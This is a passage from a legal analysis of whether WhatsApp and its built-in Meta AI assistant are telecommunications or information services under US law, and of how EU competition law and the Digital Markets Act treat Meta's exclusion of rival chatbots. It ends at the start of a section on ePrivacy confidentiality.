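The closest official precedent for WhatsApp is a ruling on ordinary text messages. The campaign group Public Knowledge asked the FCC to treat texting as common carriage in 2007, and Twilio, a company that sends messages for businesses, did the same in 2015. They argued that phone companies simply relayed what users had written. Classifying texting as common carriage would have made it harder for phone companies to block messages.

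In December 2018, the FCC refused to classify text messaging as a common carrier service. Pipeline (2018), a telecoms trade magazine, reported three votes for the decision and a dissent from Jessica Rosenworcel. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, voted for it.

The FCC's *Petitions for Declaratory Ruling on Regulatory Status of Wireless Messaging Service* (2019), the published summary, gives the reasoning in steps:

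1. Texting stores and retrieves information. If the recipient's phone is off, a messaging centre keeps the text until the phone comes back on.
2. Texting also transforms information. The network may split a long message into segments or compress a photograph to suit the receiving phone.
3. Customers see one finished product that includes these functions. Many prefer texting to calling because nobody has to be available at the other end.
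4. The processing is "inextricably intertwined" with the transmission, since texting does not work without it. The whole product is therefore an information service.

The FCC also mentioned that customers can program some texting services to send automatic replies, which it counted as information processing. An assistant that composes a new answer to each message does far more processing.

The ruling is weakest in answering the argument that texts arrive "without change in the form or content". A phone company that splits a message in two and puts it back together has hardly altered what the sender wrote. Storing a message temporarily may also be only a way to deliver it, like a sorting office holding a letter overnight. The FCC replied that these functions mattered to customers and did not merely help the companies run their networks.

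Policy also played a large part. The FCC generally treats it as unlawful for carriers to block phone calls, with specific exceptions, and it feared that the same rule would let spam flood text messaging. It pointed to the roughly 30 billion robocalls Americans had received the year before. It also declined to impose a duty of non-discrimination by any other means, and left unfair blocking to antitrust law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency.

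### The Sixth Circuit's ruling on broadband

Meanwhile, the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 so that it could impose net neutrality, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It reversed that classification in 2018 and restored it in 2024. Courts had accepted the 2015 and 2018 classifications under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required them to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

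The Sixth Circuit therefore had to decide for itself how best to read the statute. On 2 January 2025 it held that broadband is an information service and set aside the FCC's 2024 order.

The court relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". A provider does not have to generate or process information itself if it gives customers the ability to do so, as a broadband company does when it lets them retrieve films from Netflix and search results from Google. The history of the 1996 definitions also supported this reading, since they followed a 1980 FCC decision that had separated "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services, which added computer processing.

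The FCC objected that the argument would also make the telephone an information service, since people use it to obtain information from a friend or a customer-service agent. The court answered by distinguishing a thought from stored data. In a phone call, a speaker creates the information by speaking and the network passes it on. Retrieving information, in the statute's sense, means interacting with data on a computer.

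This distinction matters for an assistant that people address as if it were a friend. Tom's exchange with Meta AI may feel like a phone call, but there is no human at the other end whose thoughts the network is carrying. The court's remark that computers "do not 'generate' ideas or thoughts as such" need not exclude a language model from the definition. The judges were explaining that "information" means knowledge in a recorded form, and the assistant's reply is text that a computer produces and transmits.

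### What the rulings mean for WhatsApp

Neither decision directly concerned WhatsApp. The 2018 ruling covers only the text and picture messages that phone companies provide, and it mentions messaging apps merely as alternatives customers can switch to.

In one respect, WhatsApp has a better claim to be a carrier than texting does. Its servers cannot read an end-to-end encrypted message, so they cannot reformat it for the recipient's phone as a phone company can, and Maya's phone decrypts exactly what Jakub's phone encrypted. The Sixth Circuit's remarks about voicemail also support treating WhatsApp as a carrier. The court accepted that voicemail may be an information service, but said it does not change the status of telephone service, whose core is transparent transmission. By analogy, occasionally storing an undelivered message should not decide a messaging app's status, and neither should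 offering an optional assistant.

The arguments against carrier status are stronger. WhatsApp users bring their own internet connection, so another company does most of the transmission. The FCC relied on a similar point in 2004, when it classified Free World Dialup, a free service for voice calls between computers, as an information service. The 2025 ruling makes it even harder to treat an app as telecommunications, because the court classified even the broadband connection the app runs on as an information service. WhatsApp also doesn't charge users a fee to send messages.

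Another provision of the Act makes certain mobile services common carriers if they connect with "the public switched network", but it does not make the assistant or the app a common carrier either. The Sixth Circuit read that phrase to mean the traditional telephone system with its ten-digit numbers. WhatsApp uses phone numbers to identify people, but an ordinary WhatsApp message cannot reach a landline. The FCC had already declined to treat texting as a common carrier service under this provision, partly because 58 million fixed lines generally could not receive texts.

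Live voice calls are the part of WhatsApp most like a carrier's service, because the app passes on what two people say to each other. The points about the fee and the internet connection still apply to these calls.

Building AI deeper into the app would strengthen WhatsApp's case for being an information service. Two factors in the FCC's test are whether customers see a single product and whether the processing is inseparable from the transmission. The present assistant is easy to separate, because messaging works perfectly well without it. AI that translated, filtered and summarised every message by default would be harder to separate. A messaging company could then avoid carrier status under American law, but mostly not under European law, which divides an app by function.

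### Should dominant services be carriers anyway?

Some politicians and judges think the traditional test is the wrong one. They argue that a few companies now control the channels people depend on, as railways and telephone companies once did, and should have similar duties whatever their technology. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a 2021 opinion that this reasoning might apply to the largest digital platforms.

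Texas acted on the idea the same year with a law known as HB 20, which bars social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from removing or demoting users' posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The legislature declared that such platforms "function as common carriers". A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2022, while another blocked most of a similar Florida law and rejected the comparison with carriers.

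In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It did not decide whether platforms can be common carriers, but the majority said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed like Facebook's is expression protected by the First Amendment. It added that passing on direct messages may involve less editorial choice and so might be open to more regulation.

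For a messaging app, that remark is probably the most useful part of the decision. A state would have a better constitutional argument for requiring WhatsApp to deliver lawful messages than Texas had for regulating news feeds. It would not have the same argument for regulating the assistant, which does much more than arrange posts. HB 20 would also be a poor tool for regulating an assistant, because it protects what users post. Tom's question still appears in the group if Meta AI refuses to discuss Marsh.

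The Ohio Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2021) instead asked a court to declare Google Search a common carrier. It emphasised that Ohioans use the search engine widely and need no contract, special device or payment to do so. The attorney general, Dave Yost, objected that Google favoured its own products in the results. In May 2022 a judge declined to dismiss the suit, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022).

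Ohio lost its suit against Google in August 2025. Judge James Schuck ruled that Google does not transport property and does not hold itself out as providing results indifferently, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG's Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025). Eric Goldman, a law professor and blogger who thought the suit had no merit, quotes the central passage in *Google Search Isn't a "Common Carrier" (DUH)* (2025). The judge found that Google "creates its own product" in response to each query, compiling a new page for each user.

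An Ohio appeals court agreed on 8 June 2026, ruling for Google. The state defines a common carrier as a company that moves passengers or products for a fee and that the public can use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio's Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function* (2026). The newsletter Shopifreaks' *Google wins an Ohio appeals ruling* (2026) reports that the judges described Google's work as curation and thought carrier rules a poor fit for a free service.

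The reasoning applies more strongly to an assistant. A search results page consists largely of links to what other people have written, yet the court saw it as Google's own product. Meta AI's reply to Tom consists of sentences that did not exist before he asked. The reasoning applies less well to WhatsApp, which does carry messages for others. The ruling is also based on Ohio law, and another state could define common carriers more broadly.

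### Neutrality duties for AI models

A legislature could impose some of a carrier's duties on AI companies without treating them as carriers of messages. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for something similar in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They observe that a few companies dominate the chips, cloud computing and large models on which everyone else builds, and they propose applying the tools of utility regulation to those markets, including rules against discriminating among customers and limits on competing with those customers.

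This is neutrality towards customers, and it is workable. A company that sells access to its model could have to offer the insurer and the insurer's rival the same terms. In the direct chat, Meta would have to answer Tom on the same terms as other users in his position. Meta more or less does this already, so the rule would change little for Tom, but it could matter a great deal to a business whose own assistant runs on a competitor's model. (Whether Meta must let rival assistants into WhatsApp is a separate question, for competition law.)

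Requiring neutrality in what the assistant writes is a different and much more difficult proposal. The argument for it is that billions of people may come to rely on a few assistants for answers, and a slant in one of them would be hard to notice. A telephone company cannot favour a political party during its customers' calls, and people might want the same assurance from an assistant in the app that carries their calls.

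But a telephone company is neutral because it adds nothing to the conversation, whereas an assistant has to choose its words. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral, because choosing training data and designing the system both involve judgements. They recommend approximating neutrality instead, for example by presenting several reasonable viewpoints.

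A strict duty to answer all lawful questions alike might also stop Meta from configuring the assistant to decline questions about whether a private individual is trustworthy. Such a refusal would have protected Peter Marsh, and the duty would have removed that protection without making the assistant's answer about him more accurate.

Eugene Volokh, in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021), thought that carrier-like rules could be defensible for hosting users' posts, but much less so for a platform's own recommendations. Ashutosh Bhagwat rejected the comparison more broadly in *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers* (2022), because platforms have always moderated content and so never offered to carry everything. On either view, an assistant's reply is a poor candidate for common-carrier treatment, since it is further from hosting than a recommendation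 is. Free-speech law may also limit what a state can require an assistant to say.

The federal government has so far sought neutral output from AI models through its own purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order does not require anything of the assistant that Tom uses.

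### What follows from each label

The main differences under federal law are as follows.

| | Telecommunications service | Information service |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Must serve the public without unreasonable discrimination | No general duty to serve |
| Prices | Must be just and reasonable | Provider sets them, subject to general law |
| Rival networks | Must allow other carriers to interconnect | No duty under carrier rules |
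| Universal service fund, which subsidises phone and internet access | Must contribute | Generally no contribution |
| Harmful content | Carrier is generally not liable for customers' messages | Depends on who supplied the content |
| Main federal regulator | FCC | FTC |
| State laws | FCC can override those that effectively prohibit the service | FCC has little power to override them |

The FCC can waive many carrier duties. In its 2024 broadband order it waived price regulation, among other things, so classifying an assistant as a common carrier would not necessarily have led the FCC to set subscription prices.

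A ban on blocking would be the hardest common-carrier duty to apply to an assistant. A phone company cannot end a call because it dislikes the conversation, but Meta's classifiers do something similar when users ask for instructions on harming people. A regulator could let assistants refuse unlawful requests, but it would still have to decide which lawful requests they may decline, and telephone law contains no rule for that.

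A carrier's protection from liability would appeal to Meta. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), New York's highest court held that a phone company had not published the defamatory recordings people heard when they dialled a customer's number, because the customer had made the recordings and the company had only supplied the line and the equipment. If Ines had recorded the accusation against Marsh herself and sent it by WhatsApp, Meta could make the same argument. It cannot make that argument about a sentence its own model wrote, even if the assistant is classified as a carrier.

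Which agency has authority depends on an exemption for common carriers in the FTC's governing statute. Courts apply the exemption only to carrier activities, not to everything a phone company does. Because Meta AI is not a carrier service, the FTC can act if Meta deceives people about it, for example by misdescribing what happens to their questions.

### Can the FCC override state AI laws?

Since 2025 the Trump administration has looked for ways to displace state AI laws. The FCC seemed well suited to this because Congress expressly empowered it to pre-empt, or override, state law. Section 253 of the Communications Act forbids state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect, and section 253(d) lets the FCC pre-empt such rules.

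On 30 September 2025 the FCC raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws in two proceedings about building networks, one for wireless and one for wired. The legal news site Regulatory Oversight noted that the wired notice had only one sentence on state AI laws. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* quotes Carr as saying that the FCC can step in where state law prohibits "modern infrastructure". However, the statute refers to telecommunications services, and an assistant is not one.

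Public Knowledge, which had lost the texting case, argued that an agency can pre-empt state law only where it has authority to regulate, and called AI the "quintessential" information service. The group had long wanted the FCC to have more power over communications, but it now relied on limits that earlier FCC chairs had fought for. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, took a similar view of the FCC's limits in May 2025.

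Public Knowledge went further and suggested that AI may not even be an information service. It reasoned that information services must reach people "via telecommunications", and broadband is no longer telecommunications. That reasoning is doubtful, because the Sixth Circuit held that broadband companies do not *offer* a telecommunications service but accepted that they *use* telecommunications to provide their product. An assistant that reaches Tom over the internet still reaches him by transmission. On either reading, the FCC lacks the necessary authority over AI, so the conclusion about pre-emption holds.

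A narrower industry argument deserves more attention. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for telecoms and internet companies, asked the FCC to act where state AI requirements "materially inhibit" building or running telecoms networks. Phone companies use AI to manage traffic, for example, and a state law that made this impossible might prohibit a telecommunications service. On that theory, the FCC could set aside the law as it applied to the network. The theory would not let the FCC free Meta AI from a state rule on chatbots, because nobody needs Meta AI to run a telephone network.

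In comments on the wireless proceeding, attorneys general from nineteen states, including California and Tennessee, opposed the idea and argued that the FCC's question went far beyond its authority (state attorneys general, 2026). In the parallel wired proceeding, state attorneys general also said that one vague paragraph had not given them fair notice of which laws the FCC might pre-empt.

In a December 2025 executive order, the White House told the FCC to begin a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Carr said the next day that the FCC would do so, according to Roy's *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (2025). But a president cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. FedScoop reported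 that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, told senators the agency had "very dubious authority" here because the Communications Act does not address AI and there was no federal framework for the FCC to enforce.

The FCC took a more modest next step in the wired proceeding on 25 June 2026, when it proposed rules on how long local authorities can take over construction permits and how much they can charge. Neither the FCC's announcement (FCC, 2026) nor the official abstract of the proposal mentions AI. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026), Gomez questioned even this use of section 253. She read the provision as letting the FCC strike down state or local measures one at a time, and doubted that it allows a blanket rule. If she is right, a general pre-emption of state AI laws under section 253 would fail for that reason as well.

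Attention has since moved to other parts of the government. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement. The list did not include an FCC standard. In its proposed statement, the FTC (2026) argues that federal law on deceptive practices displaces some conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC disputes that the FTC has this power. The FTC can make this argument about an assistant only because the assistant is not a common carrier, which the FTC's own statute would exempt.

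Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported that state net neutrality laws stayed in force after the Sixth Circuit struck down the federal rules. This suggests that, unless Congress acts, a state can regulate Meta AI as an information service without FCC preemption, within the limits of other federal statutes and the Constitution.

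## Is the assistant a feature of the app or a separate product?

Telecoms law classifies a service by what it does with messages, but competition law starts from what customers want, so the two can classify Meta AI differently. If the assistant is only a feature of WhatsApp, Meta was improving its app when it added it, as any company may. If it is a separate product, Meta may have used its strength in messaging to win customers in another market, and EU law restricts how a dominant company can do that.

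The direct chat is almost certainly a separate product, and the European Commission has provisionally treated it as one in a case against Meta. The private summary is closer to a feature of the app. The Digital Markets Act has its own list of services, which Meta AI does not fit easily into.

### Why competition law counts products

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. One form of abuse is tying, which means supplying one product only together with another. A company that dominates the market for the first product can then win the market for the second without offering a better or cheaper one, because customers who need the first product receive the second anyway.

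Every product consists of parts, so the legal test for telling a tie from ordinary design is whether customers would want to get the second item from a different supplier. A shop that sells bicycles with tyres is selling one product, since hardly anyone wants a bicycle without tyres. But if the shop refuses to sell a bicycle without its own brand of lock, it is combining two products, because many customers would rather choose their own lock.

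The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, took this approach in 2007 when it upheld the Commission's finding that Microsoft had tied its media player to Windows. Microsoft argued that nobody wanted an operating system without a media player. The court answered that people did want media players from other companies, and that two products can be separate even if one is useful only alongside the other.

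American courts ask nearly the same question. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as two products because patients and surgeons asked for particular anaesthetists. In the 2001 Microsoft case, a federal appeals court pointed out a weakness in this test. Customers cannot show demand for a combination that has only just become possible, so the test may penalise the company that invents it. The court therefore required judges to weigh the benefits of adding functions to platform software against the harm to competition.

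The best argument for calling the assistant a feature is that an assistant that can detect which conversation a user is in might do things no separate app can. But an ordinary Meta AI chat makes little use of WhatsApp. A person asks questions and a model answers, which would work much the same outside WhatsApp.

### Is Meta AI tied to WhatsApp?

Meta brought its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. Soon afterwards, Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* (2025) applied the EU test for tying, which has four elements:

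1. There are two distinct products.
2. The company is dominant in the market for the first, the "tying" product.
3. Customers cannot get the first product without the second.
4. The tie is capable of excluding competitors.

On the first element, the post cites ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat, which people seek out for themselves and which all have paid versions. This is good evidence for the direct chat but weaker evidence for the private summary, because few people shop for a tool that only condenses WhatsApp messages. The group mention falls between the two, because Tom values having his friends see the answer, which only the app can provide, but another company's model could write that answer equally well.

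Dominance depends on how the authority defines the market. Network effects make dominance more likely in messaging, because people need the app that their friends use.

The third element is the most contestable. Users cannot remove Meta AI from WhatsApp, but they don't have to use it. The Commission addressed a similar point when it fined Meta almost €800 million for building Marketplace, its classified-advertising service, into Facebook. It held that a company can coerce customers into taking a product even if they don't have to use it and can use a competitor's. Meta appealed the decision. According to the blog, only Meta's assistant is available through WhatsApp's AI button and search bar.

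An icon that users can ignore is a mild form of coercion, so much of the case rests on the fourth element. The post argues that people with an assistant at hand will be less likely to try another, and that their conversations will give Meta training data that its rivals lack. Both effects are plausible, but the post predicts them without measuring either.

### The terms of October 2025

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case against Meta on 30 July 2025. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes it as a tying case. The authority alleged that Meta had used WhatsApp's position among consumer communication apps to steer people towards an assistant they had not asked for.

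Meta then gave the authorities grounds for a simpler complaint. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, had been offering their assistants on WhatsApp through its interface for businesses. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban these assistants. The ban applied immediately to companies without an account and from 15 January 2026 to those that already had one.

According to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta's new policy* (2025), Meta's ban covered companies whose primary service was AI, while other businesses could still use AI for supporting tasks such as customer service. An insurer could therefore keep its chatbot, but OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT.

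In effect, Meta's terms divided other companies' assistants into features and products. An insurer's chatbot is a feature of its insurance business, whereas ChatGPT is itself a product that OpenAI sells. The distinction resembles the European telecoms code's exception for a "minor ancillary feature", although Meta's version is part of a private contract. It also makes it hard for Meta to describe its own general-purpose assistant as a mere feature, since its terms treat OpenAI's as a product.

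### From tying to refusal of access

On 25 November 2025 the AGCM widened its case to include the new terms, and in December it ordered interim measures, which apply only during an investigation. The authority named ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Luzia as affected assistants, and Italy has 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The new complaint was that Meta had refused its competitors access. EU law traditionally makes such cases hard to win. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper through that rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal is abusive only if the network is indispensable to the competitor, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the competitor, and the owner has no objective justification.

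In February 2025 the Court set a lower threshold for platforms that their owners build for others to use. The case concerned Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to admit the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging points. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the Court did not require Enel to show that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had created the platform to share with third parties. Google could still refuse on security or technical grounds. According to *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog), it is now enough that access makes the competitor's service more attractive to consumers and that the refusal hinders competition.

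This approach suits the WhatsApp dispute well. Meta built the interface so that other businesses could reach WhatsApp users, and its terms did not restrict general-purpose assistants before October 2025. Meta could object that it opened the interface so that airlines and shops could serve their customers, not so that companies could distribute a rival to its own product. That objection would be stronger if Meta had excluded such assistants from the beginning.

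A more general criticism is that the Android Auto rule penalises companies for opening their platforms, because a company that lets outsiders in may be unable to shut them out later, while one that never does avoids the duty. The first Kluwer post accepts that the ruling may make dominant companies hesitate to open up, but argues that closed platforms lose what outsiders would have built. Meta's interface supports this argument, since much of its value comes from the businesses that use it.

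The change of theory also makes the classification question easier. In a tying case, the authority must prove that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products, while in an access case it needs to show that Meta competes with the companies it has shut out. Meta AI and ChatGPT answer the same questions for the same people, so they compete even if Meta AI is also a feature of WhatsApp.

### The Commission's order of June 2026

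The Commission opened its own investigation, case AT.41034, on 4 December 2025. The investigation first covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the AGCM was already acting. The Commission later extended it to Italy.

On 9 February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it was considering interim measures (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*, 2026). Meta readmitted the other assistants on 4 March, but for a fee. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that the Commission replied on 15 April that the fee was "in effect equivalent" to the ban, and that Meta offered one free month in May.

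The European Commission issued its order on 9 June. Its press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), distinguishes two markets. One is for consumer communication applications in the European Economic Area, where the Commission found that Meta had probably been dominant since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe explains that this finding rests on WhatsApp's large user base and on network effects, which make it hard for users to leave and for new apps to attract them. The other is for general-purpose AI assistants, where small companies and newcomers can still challenge large ones.

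These definitions put WhatsApp in the first market and Meta AI in the second, so the Commission treated the assistant as a separate product even though people open it inside the app. The insurer's chatbot falls outside the second market because it is not a general-purpose assistant.

The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. Meta must keep them in place until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If it disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

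To issue an interim order, the Commission needs to find only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, so it has not finally decided that Meta is dominant or broke the law. The order is also narrower than the complaint about tying. It lets users write to ChatGPT in its own WhatsApp thread, but it does not put ChatGPT behind WhatsApp's AI button or remove Meta AI from the app. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the Commission was asking Meta only to go back to what it had been doing.

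Tech Policy Press reported that the Italian and Brazilian authorities had secured exemptions from Meta's policy before the Commission acted, so users in those countries could keep using other assistants on WhatsApp. Brazil's case does not change the classification, because it concerned the same exclusion from the same app.

### Meta's defence

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three arguments.

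Meta argued that its rivals did not need WhatsApp. In one sense OpenAI does not, because anyone can install the ChatGPT app. This argument might have won the case under *Bronner*, but under the Android Auto ruling a competitor need not show that it would fail without access. The argument is also weaker against a small company such as the maker of Luzia than against OpenAI, because a newcomer has more to gain from an app that people already have on their phones.

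Meta had also explained the ban on technical grounds, saying that chatbots increased the volume of messages and needed a different kind of support. A real capacity problem could justify a refusal, but a limit on volume would have addressed it more directly than a total ban. Ribera said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for the change.

The argument about payment is the strongest of the three. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Meta's complaint that "some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. WhatsApp charges businesses for template messages, such as marketing and delivery updates. A chatbot mostly replies to users, so it can send a great many messages without using anything Meta charges for. Under the Android Auto ruling, a dominant company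 may sometimes ask for appropriate payment when it has to develop something to grant access.

The Commission criticizes the size and timing of the fee. Replies to users, which WhatsApp calls service messages, were free under the earlier terms, and Meta introduced its charge for AI companies only after the Commission had objected to the ban. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. A lower fee that reflected Meta's costs would be harder to condemn, and the Commission may have to specify in its final decision how much Meta can charge. For now, the order sets the price at zero.

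### The appeal

Meta appealed the European Commission's interim antitrust order on WhatsApp to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) reported the appeal on 17 August. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Meta must obey the order unless the court grants a suspension. No suspension had become public by early December 2026.

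The Commission has used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe cites a less encouraging precedent for the Commission from 2001, when it imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health. The court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew them.

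Lawyers disagree about what the Commission will have to prove in its final decision. Steptoe expects the main question to be whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to other assistants or merely attractive. Clifford Chance's reading of Android Auto implies that indispensability does not matter for a platform built for third parties. The second view fits the ruling better, and Steptoe notes that withdrawing access is easier to condemn than refusing it from the start. But if the General Court decided that Meta had never opened the interface to this kind of service, the Commission could still have to prove indispensability.

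### The categories of the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act avoids much of this argument because it does not require anyone to define a market or prove an abuse. It lists ten kinds of "core platform service" and imposes fixed duties on companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for them. Two of the ten could matter for Meta AI.

The first category is the one WhatsApp belongs to, number-independent interpersonal communications services. Meta AI probably falls outside it, as it does under the telecoms code, because the exchange involves only one person.

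The second category is the virtual assistant. Article 2(12) defines it as software that can process demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The drafters had products such as Alexa and Siri in mind. Meta AI processes questions, but it is harder to say whether it meets the second half of the definition. When it explains an insurance clause to Tom from what the model has learned, it gives him an answer, not access to a service. If it searched the web for him, booked a table or ordered a bicycle lock, it would come much closer to meeting the definition. Meta AI could therefore become a virtual assistant as Meta adds functions.

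Under the Act, an assistant is not part of WhatsApp merely because Meta built it in. The Act's annex requires companies to count integrated services separately when they belong to different categories or serve different purposes. The General Court's ruling that Messenger is more than a function of Facebook supports this reading.

The duties do not apply to every service that falls within a category. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, its service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. For a virtual assistant, the business users are developers who offer software through it. Meta AI may have enough monthly users, but it probably has too few developers. The Commission can also designate a service below these thresholds after a market investigation, but its 2023 decision on Meta listed no virtual assistant.

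Designation would do little for OpenAI in any case. A gatekeeper must let other companies' services work with its virtual assistant on the same terms as its own services. That rule would help a restaurant-booking service that wanted Meta AI to use it, but not a competitor that wanted WhatsApp users to choose a different assistant.

The messaging interoperability duty in Article 7 does not help either, because it connects people on different apps, not an assistant with its customers. The duty extends in stages to groups and calls, but these would still be conversations between people. They would have the same level of security, including end-to-end encryption where WhatsApp offers it.

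### Would the Digital Markets Act fit the dispute better?

*The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* argues that it would, and that the Italian authority used antitrust law as a back door to conduct the Act already covers, at a time when the Commission showed no sign of acting under the Act. The post relies on two provisions.

Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between services they reach through its platform. The ban stopped WhatsApp users from switching from Meta AI to ChatGPT within the app. Read literally, the provision covers the ban quite well, but it protects switching between services that are available on a platform and does not clearly oblige the gatekeeper to admit any particular one.

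Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act restricts combining personal data from a gatekeeper's different services without the user's consent. It could apply if Meta used people's reactions to Meta AI in WhatsApp to improve the assistant elsewhere. One of the Article's rules covers data that Meta uses in services it provides "separately", so Meta would have reason to call the assistant part of WhatsApp. But a ban on combining data would not require Meta to let another assistant back into the app.

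Steptoe takes the opposite view, that none of the Act's obligations properly fits. The Act's text largely supports this. Article 6(12) requires fair and non-discriminatory access for businesses, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Article 6(3) lets users remove preinstalled apps, but only from operating systems. The legislators wrote duties for the access problems they knew, and did not foresee AI companies reaching customers through a messaging app. Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* makes a similar criticism of the Act's "static rulebook".

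The Commission could use the Act against Google because the Act does require operating systems to be interoperable. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give competing assistants equal access to features of Android phones, according to *Reaching tipping point* by the law firm Hausfeld. Google has until August 2027 to carry out most of the measures, whereas Meta had five working days. The lack of a suitable duty explains the Commission's choice of antitrust law for WhatsApp better than urgency, which Hausfeld suggests may be the reason, since the Act also allows interim measures.

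Hogan Lovells, another law firm, sees a willingness to bring AI agents formally within the Act. Naming assistants in the list of services would not settle a dispute like this one unless legislators also added messaging services to the access duty in Article 6(12), because the dispute is about access to WhatsApp.

### Separate under one law, a feature under another

A service can count as a separate product under antitrust law without being regulated under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission fined Meta under antitrust law for tying Marketplace to Facebook, which presupposes that they are two products. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Marketplace's designation under the Act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Akt o digitalnim tržištima* (2026).

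Meta AI can be a separate product in antitrust law, because people want assistants from other companies, and also an added function of WhatsApp under a statute that looks at the app as a whole. A classification under one law does not bind the authority that applies the other.

Meta's statements about the assistant in one case may be useful evidence in another. If Meta tells the General Court that Meta AI is an integral part of WhatsApp, a data protection authority could ask why a service that promises not to read users' messages includes an assistant that reads their questions. Telling the authority that the two are separate would give the Commission an admission it could use in its tying case.

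## Does European confidentiality law treat the assistant as a party to the chat?

Meta promises WhatsApp users that it cannot read their personal messages, and EU law would forbid most such reading even if it could. The European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, protects messages against everyone outside the conversation, including the company that carries them. When Meta AI answers Tom, Meta's systems process his question. Whether Meta needed anyone's permission to do so depends on whether it was outside the conversation.

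Meta is best seen as a party to any message that someone addresses to the assistant. It is not a party to the rest of the chat, and one member cannot make it one on behalf of the others. The private summary is the hardest case, because the assistant processes messages that their authors addressed to other people.

### What the Directive prohibits

Article 5(1) requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" by anyone other than the users, unless the users concerned consent. The ban also covers traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. National law may allow exceptions, for example to investigate crime, and a carrier may store a message to the extent needed to deliver it.

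The Directive defines a communication as information that passes between "a finite number of parties" through a public electronic communications service. It defines a user as a natural person who uses such a service. Consent means the same as in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, so it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

The ePrivacy Directive works through national statutes, which affects where a complaint goes. Under the GDPR, Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead on Meta for the whole EU because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. The ePrivacy Directive has no such arrangement, so another country's authority can apply its own confidentiality law to WhatsApp without waiting for the Irish regulator.

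### How messaging apps came under it

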